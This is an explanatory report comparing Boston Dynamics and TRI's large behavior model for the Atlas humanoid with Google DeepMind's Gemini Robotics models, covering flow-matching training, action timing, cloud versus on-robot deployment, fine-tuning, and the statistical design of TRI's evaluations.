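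For Atlas, the team kept this approach but changed the training objective to flow matching, which Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*, had developed for images. Boston Dynamics named the objective without printing a formula. Lin, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, wrote it out for a later TRI model. Two of their co-authors, Mengchao Zhang and Mark Zolotas, had worked on the Atlas LBM. Adapted to Atlas's inputs, it has two parts. Training first blends a recorded action chunk with noise:

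$$A_t^{\tau} = \tau A_t + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon$$

The loss then measures how well the network predicts the way from the noise to the recording:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left\| v_\theta(O_t,\, \ell,\, A_t^{\tau},\, \tau) - (A_t - \epsilon) \right\|^2\,\right]$$

- $t$ is a moment in a demonstration, and $A_t$ is the chunk of 48 actions recorded from that moment on.
- $\epsilon$ is a set of random numbers of the same size as $A_t$, from a normal distribution.
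- $\tau$ is a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the blend $A_t^{\tau}$ is pure noise, and at 1 it is the recorded chunk.
- $O_t$ stands for the images and proprioception at time $t$, and $\ell$ for the language prompt.
- $v_\theta$ is the network's output, and $\theta$ is its parameters.
- $A_t - \epsilon$ is the correct answer, the difference between the recording and the noise.
- The double bars with the exponent 2 mean the sum of the squared errors, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many demonstrations, noise samples and values of $\tau$.

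For example, suppose the recorded height of a hand is 0.80 and the noise is −0.40. If $\tau$ is 0.25, the blend is 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × (−0.40) = −0.10, and the correct answer is 0.80 − (−0.40) = 1.20. Moving from −0.10 at a rate of 1.20 for the remaining 0.75 gives −0.10 + 0.90 = 0.80, the recorded height.

When Atlas is working, the software starts with noise. It has no recording to aim for, so it uses the network to predict the direction, takes a small step that way, and repeats both steps until $\tau$ reaches 1. The result is a new chunk of actions that resembles what operators did in similar situations.

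Flow matching can give each training example a straight path from noise to data. Lipman and colleagues found that the paths of ordinary diffusion can overshoot and double back, and that straight paths made training and generation faster. Their experiments used images, and Boston Dynamics has not explained why it chose the method, but fewer steps per prediction are useful on a robot that has to act while it computes. Switching from diffusion is a smaller change than the new name suggests, because diffusion is a special case of flow matching.

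### Timing and speed

At 30 actions per second, a chunk of 48 actions covers 1.6 seconds. Atlas generally carries out the first 24, which takes 0.8 seconds, and then the network predicts again from new images. One minute of work at normal speed needs 75 predictions.

Predicting in chunks keeps the movement consistent and gives a large network time to run. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) puts a single pass of a typical vision-language-action model (VLA) at 50 to 300 milliseconds, while the motors in a robot's joints need a new target at least every 20 milliseconds. But new images have no effect until the next prediction. If a part slips from Atlas's hand just after the network has received its images, the robot can continue as though it still held the part for up to 0.8 seconds, plus computing time. In the meantime, only the low-level controller can respond. MPC can correct the robot's balance,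 but it cannot detect that the task has gone wrong.

The model predicts each action and when the robot should take it, so the team can speed up a trained policy by shortening the intervals between actions, without retraining it. The table shows the effect, assuming that Atlas still executes 24 actions from each prediction.

| Speed | 48 actions cover | 24 actions take | Speed of the hands | Acceleration of the hands |
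|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.6 s | 0.8 s | 1× | 1× |
| 1.5× | 1.07 s | 0.53 s | 1.5× | 2.25× |
| 2× | 0.8 s | 0.4 s | 2× | 4× |
| 3× | 0.53 s | 0.27 s | 3× | 9× |

At double speed, the network has to produce a prediction every 0.4 seconds. This halves the longest wait for a new prediction, but the robot moves just as far during that wait. Acceleration along the same path grows with the square of the speed, so the motors need about four times the force to move the arm, not counting the force that holds it up against gravity. Objects don't speed up with the robot, so a dropped part falls as fast as before and a cloth takes as long to settle.

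Boston Dynamics showed a policy running at two and three times the speed of the demonstrations. It reported that policies on both Atlas and the test stand generally ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the demonstrations "without significantly affecting policy performance". It gave no success rates, and it acknowledged that the physics of some tasks prevents this speedup. The result still matters for factory work, because teleoperators are slow and a policy that only matched their speed might be too slow for a production line.

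Other researchers regard uniform speed-up as the simplest option. *SAIL* (2025) calls it the "naive approach" and uses it as a baseline for more elaborate methods. *DemoSpeedup* (2025) speeds up the training demonstrations themselves, using the variability of the actions at each moment as a guide, and reports policies up to three times as fast with no loss in task completion. *AdaTempo* (2026) points out that methods that change the speed while the robot is running need some way to choose it. If Atlas uses a single speed for the whole task, a delicate insertion limits how fast it can walk back to the cart.

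### Recovery from mistakes

The trouble early Atlas policies had with dropped parts and closed lids is a common weakness of imitation learning. Good demonstrations contain few mistakes, so when the robot makes one, its training data hardly covers the resulting situation, and its next action is likely to be worse.

The team added demonstrations of recovery and retrained the network, without having to write a detector for dropped parts. In the new recordings, images of a part on the floor came before the movements of crouching and picking it up, and the network learned this connection the same way it learned others.

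Recording a recovery is quicker than programming one, and Boston Dynamics argued that programming new behaviors "no longer requires an advanced degree and years of experience". But someone still has to notice the failure and demonstrate how to recover from it. Boston Dynamics did not report how many recordings each recovery took or how often the retrained policy succeeded. The Toyota Research Institute release described researchers closing a box and sliding it across the floor while Atlas was working. This is good evidence that the policy can react to changes in its surroundings, but the team had also trained it to handle a closed lid.

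### Which company supplied which part

Boston Dynamics supplied the robot, the test stand, MPC and the teleoperation system built on it, while TRI supplied the Ramen data and the LBM design, which grew out of Diffusion Policy. The teams shared the rest of the work, and staff from both companies developed the model and ran the data collection. Boston Dynamics credited 31 people, 16 of its own and 15 from TRI. Of the three project leads, Lucas Manuelli and Pat Marion worked for Boston Dynamics and Cousineau for TRI.

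This division made TRI easier to replace, because Boston Dynamics owned the parts that would be hardest to rebuild for Atlas. Any model that outputs targets for the hands, feet and torso could in principle take over TRI's part and use the same interface to MPC, and an operator can record demonstrations for one kind of network as well as for another.

### Limits

With this method, Atlas learns only what a person can demonstrate. Operators cannot easily demonstrate movements that are too fast to control through a headset or that depend on precise grip force. The team listed fast manipulation and control of grip force through touch as subjects for future research. For some of the harder tasks it had shown, such as handling a 22-pound car tire, the team used the test stand, which cannot fall over.

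Demonstrations also take a lot of time. For each task, the TRI LBM Team recorded an average of about 127 demonstrations on real robots, each around 37 seconds long, for a total of nearly 80 minutes of finished recordings. The operator also spends time on failed attempts and on putting the objects back after each attempt. A humanoid that has to walk, crouch and reach would probably need more. TRI has also recorded some data with handheld grippers, which don't require a robot.

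The policy is also limited by its reliance on prompts. In the team's main demonstration, Atlas sorted parts of Spot robots in three subtasks, and each began when the policy received a new prompt. A person or another program has to decide when one subtask is over and which comes next. The only history the policy receives is of recent observations, from just two moments in TRI's tabletop version, so it is poorly suited to keeping track of a long job.

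### What the team planned next

In August 2025 Boston Dynamics planned to add data from other robots and from first-person video, and to improve vision-language-action models (VLAs) with reinforcement learning. The same list of research directions included vision-language models and VLAs, partly to handle longer tasks, which the large behavior model struggled with. The partners therefore already expected to move to the kind of model that Google DeepMind builds.

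TRI also built a VLA policy, which Lin and colleagues described in February 2026. It processes images and language with a pretrained VLM instead of the smaller encoders in TRI's earlier LBM, and keeps much the same eight-layer network for generating actions. Lin and colleagues call VLAs a subclass of LBMs, so TRI does not use the two terms for rival approaches.

The change in January 2026 therefore affected who would supply the general knowledge more than it affected the method. A robotics laboratory can collect demonstrations more easily than it can produce a strong VLM. In *VLA Foundry* (2026), TRI reported that a VLA trained from scratch only matched TRI's earlier work in simulation, while a version built on Qwen3-VL, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did much better than TRI's baseline. For the February model, TRI used PaliGemma 2, a VLM that Google makes available to anyone.

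## How Gemini Robotics models control robots

Google DeepMind divides robot control between two models. An embodied reasoning (ER) model plans the job, tracks its progress and sends instructions, one at a time, to a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns each instruction into motion. On Atlas, the ER model would handle the task layer and the VLA most of the motion layer. The large behavior model (LBM) that Boston Dynamics developed with TRI covers only the motion layer.

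The Gemini Robotics Team's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes this design in the most detail. It calls the ER model the orchestrator and treats the VLA as one of the orchestrator's tools, like web search. The two models communicate in ordinary language. If someone asks a robot to pack a suitcase for London, the ER model can look up the itinerary and the weather forecast, choose suitable clothes, and send the VLA an instruction like "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The ER model then uses the camera images to judge whether the step succeeded, and either moves on or changes the plan.

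DeepMind uses two models because their roles need different strengths. The ER model keeps Gemini's general abilities, while the VLA is smaller and optimized for producing actions. On long tasks with two-armed robots, the 1.5 VLA alone made at most 44 percent of the possible progress, while the two models together often reached about 80 percent.

The ER model does not depend on DeepMind's own VLA. Hansen and Xu (2026) explain in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that developers can register any VLA or navigation program as a tool, and that DeepMind also tested the model with a person teleoperating the robot instead of a VLA. Boston Dynamics could therefore adopt the ER model and keep its LBM, which needs something else to prompt it for each subtask.

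### One instruction, from request to movement

In July 2026 DeepMind showed Apollo 2, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik, responding to the request "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf". The robot walked to a table, picked up the can, carried it a few steps to the shelves and put it in the bin (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*).

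DeepMind has not published the messages between the models during this task. The request is short enough that the VLA may have handled it alone. With both models running, the published design would work roughly like this:

1. The ER model receives the request and live video. It finds the can on the table and the green bin on the shelf, and divides the job into fetching the can and putting it away.
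2. It calls the VLA with a first instruction, such as "pick up the watering can from the table".
3. The VLA combines this sentence with the current camera images. It can first write a short description of the next movement, and it then outputs the actions. Apollo walks to the table and closes its hand around the can.
4. The ER model follows the video and estimates how much of the step is complete. When it judges that the robot is holding the can, it sends the second instruction.
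5. The VLA moves Apollo to the shelves, bends the robot down and lowers the can into the bin.
6. The ER model checks that the can is in the green bin. If it has landed beside the bin, the ER model can have the VLA repeat the last step without starting the whole job again.

The Gemini Robotics Team sorts failures into three types, and each could occur here. The ER model could make a bad plan, for example by choosing the wrong bin. It could also end a step too late or too early, and if it ends too early, Apollo could walk away while the can is still on the table. Or the VLA could drop the can even if the plan and the timing are right.

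Judgments about a moving robot quickly go out of date. In tests of the 1.5 generation, models often took so long to assess whether a step had succeeded that the answer no longer applied. Version 2 of the ER model processes a continuous video stream and can work out the next step while the robot carries out the current one. According to Hansen and Xu, this removes the times when earlier robots paused to process. Parada acknowledged that the movement itself was still slow.

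### What web pretraining adds to demonstrations

A Gemini Robotics model learns from a huge amount of text, images and video from the web before it learns to move anything. The Gemini Robotics Team's *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the paper on the first version, argues that this gives a robot general knowledge that would be hard to get from demonstrations. For example, demonstrations can teach the robot how to grip a watering can's handle, while web data can teach it what watering cans look like, including ones of other shapes and colors, and what "bottom shelf" means.

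DeepMind divides the hoped-for benefit into four kinds of generalization. A robot should cope with visual changes, such as new lighting or clutter, and with changes in the instruction, such as typos or another language. It should adapt its movements to new objects and starting positions. The fourth and hardest kind is doing a new task in a new place, which combines the other three. Web data should help most directly with images and instructions, because they resemble what is on the web. Text and pictures contain much less information about how hard to squeeze a plastic handle or how a full can swings when a robot lifts it.

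Gemini 2.0, the general model behind the first version, could point to objects in a picture and draw a plausible path for a gripper without training on robot data, but it could not plan a path around obstacles. Further training for robotics improved its pointing. On a test of locating parts of objects, such as a handle, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 46.1 percent and the ER model based on it scored 71.3 percent. To build a VLA, DeepMind also had to train on recorded robot actions.

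*How we built the new family of Gemini Robotics models* (Meares, 2025) describes how Parada's team informally checked for general knowledge. They asked ALOHA, a pair of robot arms with pincer-like grippers that many laboratories use, to do new tasks with objects it had not seen before. Such tests are good for finding surprising successes, but they don't measure how often the robot fails.

Version 1.5 also lets the VLA use Gemini's language ability during movement. The VLA can write out its next step before acting, first as a goal ("pick up the yellow tennis ball") and then as a motion ("left arm moves forward"). Turning a long instruction directly into motor commands is hard, and writing out the steps splits it into two easier tasks. A model trained on web text is already good at breaking "sort the clothes by color" into short steps, so it only has to learn from the robot data how to carry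 out short steps.

In one recorded run, a water bottle slipped from Apollo's right hand and landed near its left. The VLA then wrote an instruction to pick up the bottle with the left hand. Boston Dynamics and TRI had instead used recorded demonstrations to teach Atlas to pick up dropped parts. Written reasoning might reduce the need for such recordings, although a single run cannot show by how much, and the VLA still needs to have learned the left-handed grasp. Engineers can also read the text when a task goes wrong, but it does not prove what caused a movement, because the VLA's actions can differ from what it writes.

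### From the first version to 2.5

DeepMind released four main versions of Gemini Robotics between March 2025 and November 2026.

| Version | Main additions | Robots shown | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics, March 2025 | ER model and VLA built on Gemini 2.0 | ALOHA; specialized versions for two Franka arms and Apollo | ER for trusted testers; VLA not public |
| 1.5, September 2025 | Motion transfer between robots; written reasoning before acting | ALOHA, two Franka arms and Apollo, all with one model | ER for developers, in preview; VLA not public |
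| 2, July 2026 | Whole-body control; five-fingered hands; several robots together | Apollo 2 and Franka Duo; On-Device model on Dexmate, SO101 and Trossen robots | ER for developers; VLA and On-Device model for early-access partners |
| 2.5, November 2026 | A more dexterous, faster and more reliable VLA | Apollo 2, including in two Mercedes-Benz plants | VLA for Google's robotics partners |

*Gemini Robotics brings AI into the physical world* (Parada, 2025) introduced the first version as a way to use Gemini's reasoning beyond the digital realm. DeepMind adapted the VLA to a pair of Franka arms and to Apptronik's first Apollo, but each needed its own specialized copy. The team later acknowledged that these copies could do little beyond variations of the tasks they had trained on. During 2025 DeepMind also released Gemini Robotics On-Device, a smaller VLA that runs on the robot and also needed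 a separate copy for each body. Google's *Gemini 2.5 for robotics and embodied intelligence* presented examples from four trusted testers, including Boston Dynamics and its competitor Agility Robotics.

With version 1.5, a single VLA could control all three robots without extra training for any of them. DeepMind attributed this partly to motion transfer, a method of training on data from several robots so that skills carry over between them. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that other robots could do tasks that only ALOHA had been shown in training.

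To measure how much motion transfer contributed, the team trained three versions of the VLA: one on data from a single robot, one on data from all the robots, and one on the combined data with motion transfer. They tested each robot on tasks that only a different robot had learned. The results depended on how much data a robot already had. ALOHA had plenty, and other robots' recordings helped it little until the team used motion transfer. The Franka arms had a moderate amount and benefited from both the added recordings and motion transfer. Apollo had the least data and gained the most from the other robots' recordings, but motion transfer helped it less. The team suggested that a humanoid may be too different from a pair of tabletop arms for the method to align their movements well.

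This result matters for Atlas, which is also a humanoid with little data. Recordings from DeepMind's other robots would probably help it, as TRI's tabletop recordings were meant to help the LBM. But motion transfer may help Atlas less than it helped in DeepMind's best examples, unless it works better between two humanoids. By 2026 DeepMind had data from Apollo, which is much more similar to Atlas than ALOHA is.

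DeepMind opened the ER model to outsiders before the VLA. Google's *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* offered it to developers through the Gemini API, which lets outside software call Google's models, and gave the example of a robot that looks up local recycling rules before sorting rubbish. In April 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) upgraded only the ER model, to version 1.6, with better spatial reasoning and the ability to combine several camera views.

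Version 2, in July 2026, brought the biggest change for humanoids. The Robot Report noted that DeepMind's earlier models had controlled only Apollo's upper body, for tasks at a table. The new VLA could also make the robot walk, crouch and stretch. It controlled a five-fingered hand with 22 degrees of freedom well enough to tie knots and seal a ziplock bag, and it could still use simple two-fingered grippers. The ER model could now coordinate several robots, so Apollo 2 and a pair of Franka arms could share a job. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* quoted Parada on the aim of building an "intelligence layer that can be used by every robot".

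*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the latest VLA on 10 November 2026. Its best-documented use is in car plants. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Apollo 2 worked on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. It took metal brackets from bins of loose parts in the order the line needed and put them in the matching containers. The ER model tracked the workflow and the 2.5 VLA moved the arms and hands. A competitor's humanoid was thus already using DeepMind's software to try work very close to the parts sequencing that Hyundai wants Atlas to do at scale in 2028.

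In July, Google DeepMind said it was still working towards human-level dexterity. By the end of the year, its *Gemini Robotics 2.5* advertised that capability. The company's examples, such as tying a bow on a gift box or moving liquid with a pipette, are impressive for a robot, but a few difficult tasks do not show that it can match human hands in general.

### On the robot and in the cloud

A larger model can draw on more knowledge, but it also needs more computing power. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) explains that models with billions of parameters are hard to fit within a robot's limits on power and weight. Running them in a data center solves this problem but makes the robot wait for the network, so each answer it receives is based on an earlier view of the scene.

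DeepMind's first VLA had two parts. The larger one, called the backbone, ran in the cloud and interpreted the images and the instruction. DeepMind made it by distilling the ER model, which means training a smaller model to reproduce the ER model's outputs. The smaller part, the action decoder, ran on the robot. It turned the backbone's output into movements and compensated for the backbone's delay. The backbone responded in under 160 milliseconds, and the whole process, from camera image to action chunk, took about 250 milliseconds. A hand moving at one meter per second travels 25 centimeters in that time. That delay is acceptable when the robot reaches for a watering can on a table, but far too long for catching a falling one.

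A walking robot also cannot wait that long to correct its balance, so it needs a fast controller on board regardless of what runs in the cloud. A factory also has to decide what its robots should do when the connection fails, since a humanoid would fall over if it just switched off its motors.

The On-Device model runs on the robot itself, and Parada recommended version 2 of it for robots that must work without network delays or an internet connection. It is a smaller model and presumably has less general knowledge, but DeepMind has not published how much less capable it is. Atlas could in principle use the ER model in a data center and the On-Device VLA on the robot. A late answer from the ER model would then delay the next step of the job but not interrupt a movement.

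### Adapting the On-Device model to a new robot

DeepMind reported in July 2026 that it could adapt the On-Device model to a new two-armed robot within a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. It demonstrated this on robots from Dexmate and Trossen and on the SO101, a small low-cost arm. These robots differ greatly in shape, sensors and joints.

The process is ordinary imitation learning, except that the model has already learned to connect words and images with movements on other robots. It mostly needs the new demonstrations to learn how to make those movements with this particular body.

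DeepMind's figure of 200 examples is higher than TRI's average of about 127 demonstrations for each task on its real robots. At TRI's average length of 37 seconds, 200 examples would come to about two hours. DeepMind did not specify whether its figure is for each task or for the robot as a whole. If the 200 examples cover many tasks, DeepMind needs far fewer demonstrations than TRI. If they cover only one task, DeepMind saves few demonstrations or none, and its advantage over TRI is that it starts with an unfamiliar robot.

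A humanoid appears to need more demonstrations. *CLIFT* (Chen, Srikanth et al., 2026), a University of California, Berkeley project with two co-authors from Google DeepMind, adapted the On-Device model to the G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree. The researchers recorded two hours of teleoperation for each of three tasks: packing a box, inserting a bottle into a cup carrier, and passing a plate between hands. The operator wore a virtual-reality headset and ankle trackers, much as Boston Dynamics' operators do.

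The Berkeley team never had access to the model itself. It sent recordings to DeepMind's fine-tuning service and got back a trained policy. In mathematical terms, the service is a function

$$\mathcal{F}_{SFT}: \mathcal{D} \mapsto \pi, \qquad \mathcal{D} = \{(o_t, \ell, \mathbf{a}_t)\}$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of recordings, $o_t$ is what the robot observed at time $t$, $\ell$ is the instruction, $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the action chunk that followed, and $\pi$ is the finished policy. This rules out standard reinforcement learning, which has to adjust a model's parameters directly or at least know how likely the model considered each action.

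Chen and colleagues found a way around this restriction. They ran the policy 100 times on each task and used a separate model to score how well the robot was doing at each moment. They then gave every action chunk a total:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^H r_H$$

Here $r_0$ is the score when the chunk starts, $r_1$ is the score one moment later, and so on. $H$ is how far ahead the sum extends, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later scores count for less. For example, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, the total is 1 + 0.45 + 0 = 1.45. The team compared each chunk with others that began from a similar-looking situation and labeled the best 30 percent "positive" and the rest "negative". They then sent all the labeled data back to the service. When the robot was working, they always gave the policy the "positive" label, which steered it towards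 the better actions. After two rounds, the robot succeeded almost every time.

A customer can therefore keep improving a Gemini policy from a robot's own experience without access to the model's internals. Boston Dynamics has long experience with reinforcement learning and would want to use it on Atlas. As DeepMind's research partner, the company may have deeper access to Gemini than the Berkeley team, but neither company has published the terms. Google DeepMind has a waitlist for others who want access.

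### Gemini Robotics and the Atlas LBM compared

The Atlas LBM and DeepMind's VLAs both learn from teleoperated demonstrations, pool data from different robots, follow instructions in ordinary language and predict actions in chunks. The table shows how their designs differ.

| | Atlas LBM | Gemini Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting knowledge | Robot demonstrations, with small image and language encoders | Gemini's training on web text, images and video, followed by robot data |
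| Model size | 450 million parameters | Not published |
| Planning | A person or another program supplies a prompt for each subtask | The ER model plans; the VLA can divide each step further |
| Legs | The policy sets targets for the feet; MPC keeps the balance | Not controlled before version 2; method since then not published |
| New body | Pooled training data, but no published transfer to a new robot | One VLA for several bodies; On-Device model adapts to two-armed robots |

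DeepMind's clearest advantage is the knowledge its models start with. A car plant contains thousands of parts, and Boston Dynamics cannot record demonstrations with all of them. A VLA that already recognizes most objects could let Atlas reuse a grasp on a part it has never handled. The advantage is smaller if Atlas repeats one job with the same few parts, because demonstrations can then cover nearly everything it will see.

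The effect of model size is harder to judge. The Gemini Robotics Team confirmed that the 1.5 VLA is smaller than the ER model but did not give a parameter count for either. If DeepMind's VLA has billions of parameters, as many VLAs do, it is several times as large as the LBM and harder to run on Atlas's own computers. DeepMind could offset any loss of speed by running it on faster hardware in a data center, but Atlas would then depend on its network connection.

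The ER model can also direct the LBM, so the difference in planning matters least for the choice between partners. For a factory job where the order of steps rarely changes, an ordinary program may be more reliable than a model that makes a new plan each time.

For Boston Dynamics, the most important unanswered technical question is whether DeepMind's VLA keeps the robot balanced without a separate controller. DeepMind advertises control "from feet to fingertips" and says that version 2.5 dynamically balances the robot's center of gravity. If this is literally true, the VLA does the work of Boston Dynamics' balance controller. But TRI made a similar claim for the LBM, which leaves the balancing to MPC. DeepMind's VLA may also rely on a separate controller that DeepMind doesn't mention in its publicity.

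In the Berkeley experiment, for example, the On-Device model set joint angles for the arms and hands but gave the legs only a walking speed and direction. A separate controller, trained with reinforcement learning, moved the legs and kept the robot upright. This gives the VLA less control over the legs than the Atlas LBM has, which sets where each foot goes. A command for speed and direction cannot specify the wide stance that Atlas needs to reach into a low tote. Apollo 2 may work differently, since DeepMind demonstrated it crouching and bending, which the Berkeley tasks did not require.

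Boston Dynamics could keep MPC if DeepMind trained the VLA to output the same kind of targets as the LBM. If the VLA commanded the joints directly instead, Boston Dynamics would have to give up a part of the system that it has more experience with than DeepMind does. A gradual approach seems more likely, because a mistake in the balance layer can damage an expensive robot.

Adapting a model to a new robot body also matters to Boston Dynamics because the product version of Atlas has different hands from the prototype. DeepMind has more published experience moving a model between robots, and it has worked with a more complex hand than the one on Atlas. However, its figure of fewer than 200 examples is for two-armed robots, and it has not published an equivalent for a walking humanoid.

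### What DeepMind has not published

TRI described its tabletop LBM in enough detail for another well-equipped laboratory to build something similar, but DeepMind has not published enough about Gemini Robotics for anyone to do the same. It has not disclosed the size of its models or how motion transfer works. The 1.5 paper explains the purpose of motion transfer and measures its effect, but describes the method only as a combination of a new architecture and a new way of training. The paper says the robot data covers "thousands of diverse tasks" but gives neither the exact number of tasks nor the hours of data, both of which TRI published for its own collection.

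DeepMind has been similarly selective in what it disclosed about the Mercedes-Benz trial. The company reported a 96 percent success rate, but the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) pointed out that DeepMind did not say how many attempts were made, how long the task took, or whether the robot kept up with the production line.

Secrecy is normal for a commercial model and doesn't mean the model works badly. But Boston Dynamics' engineers know how the LBM works internally, whereas if they can use Gemini only through a fine-tuning service, they would depend on Google for every improvement to the underlying model.

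### Whether Gemini has run on Atlas

As of early December 2026, neither company appears to have reported a Gemini Robotics model controlling Atlas. Version 2 came out almost seven months after the partnership began, and DeepMind demonstrated its whole-body control on Apollo 2. Boston Dynamics appears in that announcement only in the acknowledgments, where Parada thanked it, Apptronik and the German company Agile Robots for their support. The factory trial of version 2.5 also used Apollo 2.

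DeepMind has shown its software on another Boston Dynamics robot, Spot. In Hansen and Xu's demonstration, the ER 2 model directed Spot to fetch a bag of popcorn in response to a spoken or written request. The model called Spot's existing programs for walking and moving its arm, and no VLA was involved. The demonstration therefore shows that Gemini can handle the task layer on a Boston Dynamics robot while the company's own software produces all the motion.

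DeepMind was due to receive some of the first product Atlas robots in 2026, so its researchers have very probably tried Gemini on them privately. They have not published any results, perhaps because they are waiting for better ones or because Hyundai wants to choose when to show its robot. For now, the best public evidence of how Gemini would control Atlas comes from Apollo 2, a competitor's robot with different joints and hands.

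## What controlled tests of the two model families found

Neither Boston Dynamics nor its partners appear to have published success rates for a learned policy on Atlas, so the controlled tests described here were run on other robots. Toyota Research Institute (TRI) tested its large behavior models (LBMs) on pairs of Franka arms at a table to find out whether a policy gets better at one task by learning many others first, and it published its methods in unusual detail. Google DeepMind has tested Gemini Robotics mainly on ALOHA, Franka arms and Apollo. Its tests cover more robots and abilities than TRI's, and they usually measure how much a new version improves on the last.

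### How TRI set up its comparison

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* compares policies that share one network design but learned from different data. The single-task policy learned only from demonstrations of the task being tested. The pretrained LBM learned from the whole collection of almost 1,700 hours. The fine-tuned LBM is the pretrained one after further training on demonstrations of the tested task.

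Some of the tasks, such as turning a mug right side up, were already in the pretraining data, and TRI called these "seen". For the "unseen" tasks, it designed longer jobs that its operators had not recorded before, including slicing an apple, setting a breakfast table and installing a bike rotor. These jobs were unseen only in pretraining, because both the single-task policy and the fine-tuned LBM learned from demonstrations of them before the test. The results therefore do not show a robot doing something it had never been taught.

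TRI ran many of the tests twice, once in conditions like those in the training data and once after changing something, such as the lighting or the positions of objects. Researchers call such a change a distribution shift.

On the real robots, an evaluator set up one arrangement of objects and ran every policy on it without knowing which was which, to keep the evaluator's expectations from influencing the scores. The policies ran in random order, which spread any gradual change, such as fading daylight, evenly over them. Between runs, the evaluator put the objects back by matching the live camera view to a picture of the starting arrangement.

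TRI recorded whether each rollout succeeded and how many milestones the robot reached. A robot that completes seven of ten milestones gets 70 percent for task completion, even though the rollout counts as a failure. Other staff then checked about 27 percent of nearly 2,700 real rollouts, some of them from earlier rounds of testing. They disagreed with the original success verdict in 2.31 percent of cases.

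The published results use 1,800 real rollouts, which the design accounts for exactly:

| Test on real robots | Task and condition pairs | Policies | Rollouts each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen tasks, normal conditions | 3 | 3 | 50 | 450 |
| Seen tasks, changed conditions | 5 | 3 | 50 | 750 |
| Unseen tasks, normal conditions | 5 | 2 | 50 | 500 |
| Breakfast table, LBM fine-tuned on less data | 1 | 2 | 50 | 100 |

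TRI also ran more than 47,000 rollouts in simulation, generally 200 per policy on each task. It made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates of around 50 percent, where differences between policies are easiest to see. The absolute rates are therefore a poor guide to how reliable an LBM would be on a factory job, and TRI regards the relative rates as the important result.

### What training on many tasks improved

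When TRI pooled the results by task group, the fine-tuned LBM beat the single-task policy in every group. On individual tasks, the results were often too close to tell which was better. The table shows the number of tasks on which the fine-tuned LBM had a higher success rate with 95 percent confidence.

| Tasks | Setting | Normal conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | Real | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
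| Seen | Simulated | 3 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Unseen, simple | Simulated | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Unseen, complex | Real | 2 of 5 | Not tested |
| Unseen, complex | Simulated | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The row of 16 simulated tasks gives the best evidence for robustness. Changing the conditions lowered every policy's success on most tasks, but it hurt the single-task policies more, and the number of tasks on which the LBM clearly beat them rose from 3 to 10. Factory robots often face similar changes, such as a cart parked at a slightly different angle.

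Few rollouts of either policy succeeded on the complex tasks, so task completion is more informative than success rate. By that measure, the fine-tuned LBM was clearly better on four of the five real tasks, and on four of the five simulated tasks in both conditions. The LBM sometimes set the whole breakfast table, which the single-task policy never did.

Pretraining sometimes made performance worse. When turning a cup upside down in simulation, the fine-tuned LBM succeeded in only 33.5 percent of rollouts, well below the single-task policy. The robot never left its starting position in 89 of the 200 rollouts, but it no longer froze when TRI changed the conditions. On another simulated task, stacking plates, the LBM did worse only under changed conditions, and the researchers found no pattern in its mistakes.

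The LBM without fine-tuning is probably more relevant to Atlas, because Boston Dynamics described training one network on all its recordings together and then directing it with prompts. In TRI's tests, this kind of policy had some success under normal conditions at every task it had seen in training, which no single-task policy could do. In simulation, it performed about as well overall as the single-task policies. On the real robots, it was clearly worse in three of eight comparisons and clearly better in none. After the tests, TRI discovered an error in how it had scaled the pretraining data, which may have lowered this policy's performance.

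So TRI's headline results come from versions of a general model that were fine-tuned for individual tasks. To get the same benefit on Atlas, Boston Dynamics might have to fine-tune a separate copy of the LBM for each job, which would lose some of the convenience of having one policy for everything.

### Why the number of rollouts matters

Suppose that policy A succeeds in 40 of 50 rollouts (80 percent) and policy B in 35 of 50 (70 percent). Each rate is only an estimate of how often the policy would succeed over a very large number of attempts. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for that long-run rate:

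$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed success rate, $n$ is the number of rollouts, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. The formula gives 67 to 89 percent for policy A and 56 to 81 percent for policy B, so policy B could easily be the better one.

The TRI LBM Team points out, however, that two policies' intervals can overlap even when a direct test shows that the policies differ. In this example, the direct test is also inconclusive. The observed difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from about −7 to +27, so the true difference could be zero.

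If two policies succeeded in 80 and 70 percent of 200 rollouts each, the p-value would be about 0.02, meaning that two equally good policies would produce a gap at least this large about 2 percent of the time. That is below the usual 5 percent threshold. But TRI compared three policies on its seen tasks, which takes three pairwise tests, and each additional test raises the chance of a false positive. TRI therefore divided the 5 percent among the tests, which lowered the threshold for each to about 1.7 percent, and the gap would narrowly fail to qualify. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting such a gap in a single test at the 5 percent threshold, researchers need about 290 rollouts per policy.

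This is why so many of TRI's individual comparisons on real robots were inconclusive. Pooling three tasks with 50 rollouts each helped because it gave 150 rollouts per policy. Large differences need far fewer rollouts. If one policy succeeds in nine of ten attempts and another in none, those attempts are enough to show which is better.

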